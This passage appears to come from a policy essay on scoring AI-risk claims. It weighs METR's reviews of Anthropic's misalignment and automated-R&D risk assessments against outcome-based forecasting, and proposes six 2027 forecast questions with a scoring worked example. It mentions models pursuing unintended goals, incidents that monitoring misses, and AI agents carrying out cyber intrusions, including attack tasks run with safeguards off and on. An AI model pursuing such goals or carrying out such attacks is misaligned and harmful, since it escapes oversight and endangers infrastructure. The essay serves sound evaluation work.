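Some of the most important claims about AI risk may be impossible to score in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment here means pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The claim concerns a hidden fact about existing models, and no event by a set date would confirm it. A reviewer can still assess whether the evidence supports it.

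Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because its safeguards or training were convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If no catastrophe followed, a score based on outcomes would have marked Anthropic as right without showing that its conclusion might stop holding as its models improved.

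Reviews can also improve an assessment before anything goes wrong. After METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI that automates research, it issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the company's text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

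In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that the science is too young even for auditing, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra says more evidence is needed, and that outside investigators should help produce and publish it. If Cotra is right, an institute that rushed to attach percentages to such claims would be estimating the probability of something that nobody had yet defined.

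But a review also depends on judgement, and reviewers can be wrong without anyone finding out. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it removed nothing. No one can score METR's opinion that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed a threshold. Cotra recognises the general problem and wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can judge them. That is hard when the evidence is commercially valuable, as Anthropic's redactions in November show.

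Reviewers could partly solve this by adding forecasts to their reviews. METR, for example, could have given a probability that Anthropic would disclose, within a year, a serious incident that its monitoring had missed. Over time, such forecasts would show whether the reviewers understood the company's weaknesses, though they would not settle whether a model was misaligned. Scoring seems the better method for events that will become visible within a year or two, while arguments about hidden or distant dangers seem better suited to review. An institute that relied on review alone would repeat the intelligence agencies' habit of checking analysts' methods but not their results.

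### Six questions for 2027

The British institute could publish the following questions in January 2027, with its own probabilities and those of outside forecasters. Zero Energy is the simulated company network that two OpenAI models solved in late 2026.

| Question | Probability format | Deadline | Source | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will an open-weight model solve Zero Energy without human help in at least half of ten or more attempts? | One percentage | 31 December | Institute's test logs | Outside laboratory |
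| 2. On a new practice network with a human security team on duty, how many of 20 attempts will the best model win? | Four percentages, for 0, 1–5, 6–14 and 15–20 wins | 30 September | Institute's test logs | Outside laboratory |
| 3. Will California's first yearly summary record at least one critical safety incident? | One percentage | 31 December | Office of Emergency Services | National Audit Office |
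| 4. In what share of incidents that the NCSC supports from February to August will an AI agent have carried out part of the intrusion? | A range with an 80% chance of containing the answer | 31 August | NCSC case files, under a published rule | Two outside investigators with clearance |
| 5. Will the first new model tested after 1 April complete at least half of 20 set attack tasks (a) with safeguards off and (b) with them on? | Two percentages | 30 September | Institute's test logs | Outside laboratory |
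| 6. Will a G7 government state publicly that an AI agent carried out an attack that stopped an essential service for 24 hours? | One percentage, in steps of 1% | 31 December | Official statements | National Audit Office |

If California published no summary, the resolver would void question 3. The institute might need to delay the result of question 5 until the developer had fixed any weakness the test revealed.

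Question 4 needs a different score because its answer is a quantity. For an 80% range, the interval score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and lower is better. If the answer were 35%, a range of 10–30% would score 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, while a range of 5–50% would score 45, so the institute would get a better score by admitting more uncertainty.

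One year of results would be weak evidence of the institute's skill. The set contains five yes-or-no forecasts, counting both halves of question 5. Suppose the institute gave one answer an 80% chance in each forecast and was perfectly calibrated. Even if the five outcomes were independent, it would have a 26% chance of scoring worse than someone who always said 50%. The outcomes would not be independent, because a jump in AI's hacking ability would affect most of the questions.

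The first year would be a better test of the system than of the institute's accuracy. It would show whether the agencies released their data on time, how often the resolvers disagreed, and whether confidential evidence led the institute to different probabilities from outsiders. Question 5 would also measure how much the safeguards on one model reduced its success at the set tasks. To learn about its accuracy, the institute would need to ask far more questions. If it asked 50 a year, on subjects varied enough to be largely independent, it would have about 100 results by the end of 2028.
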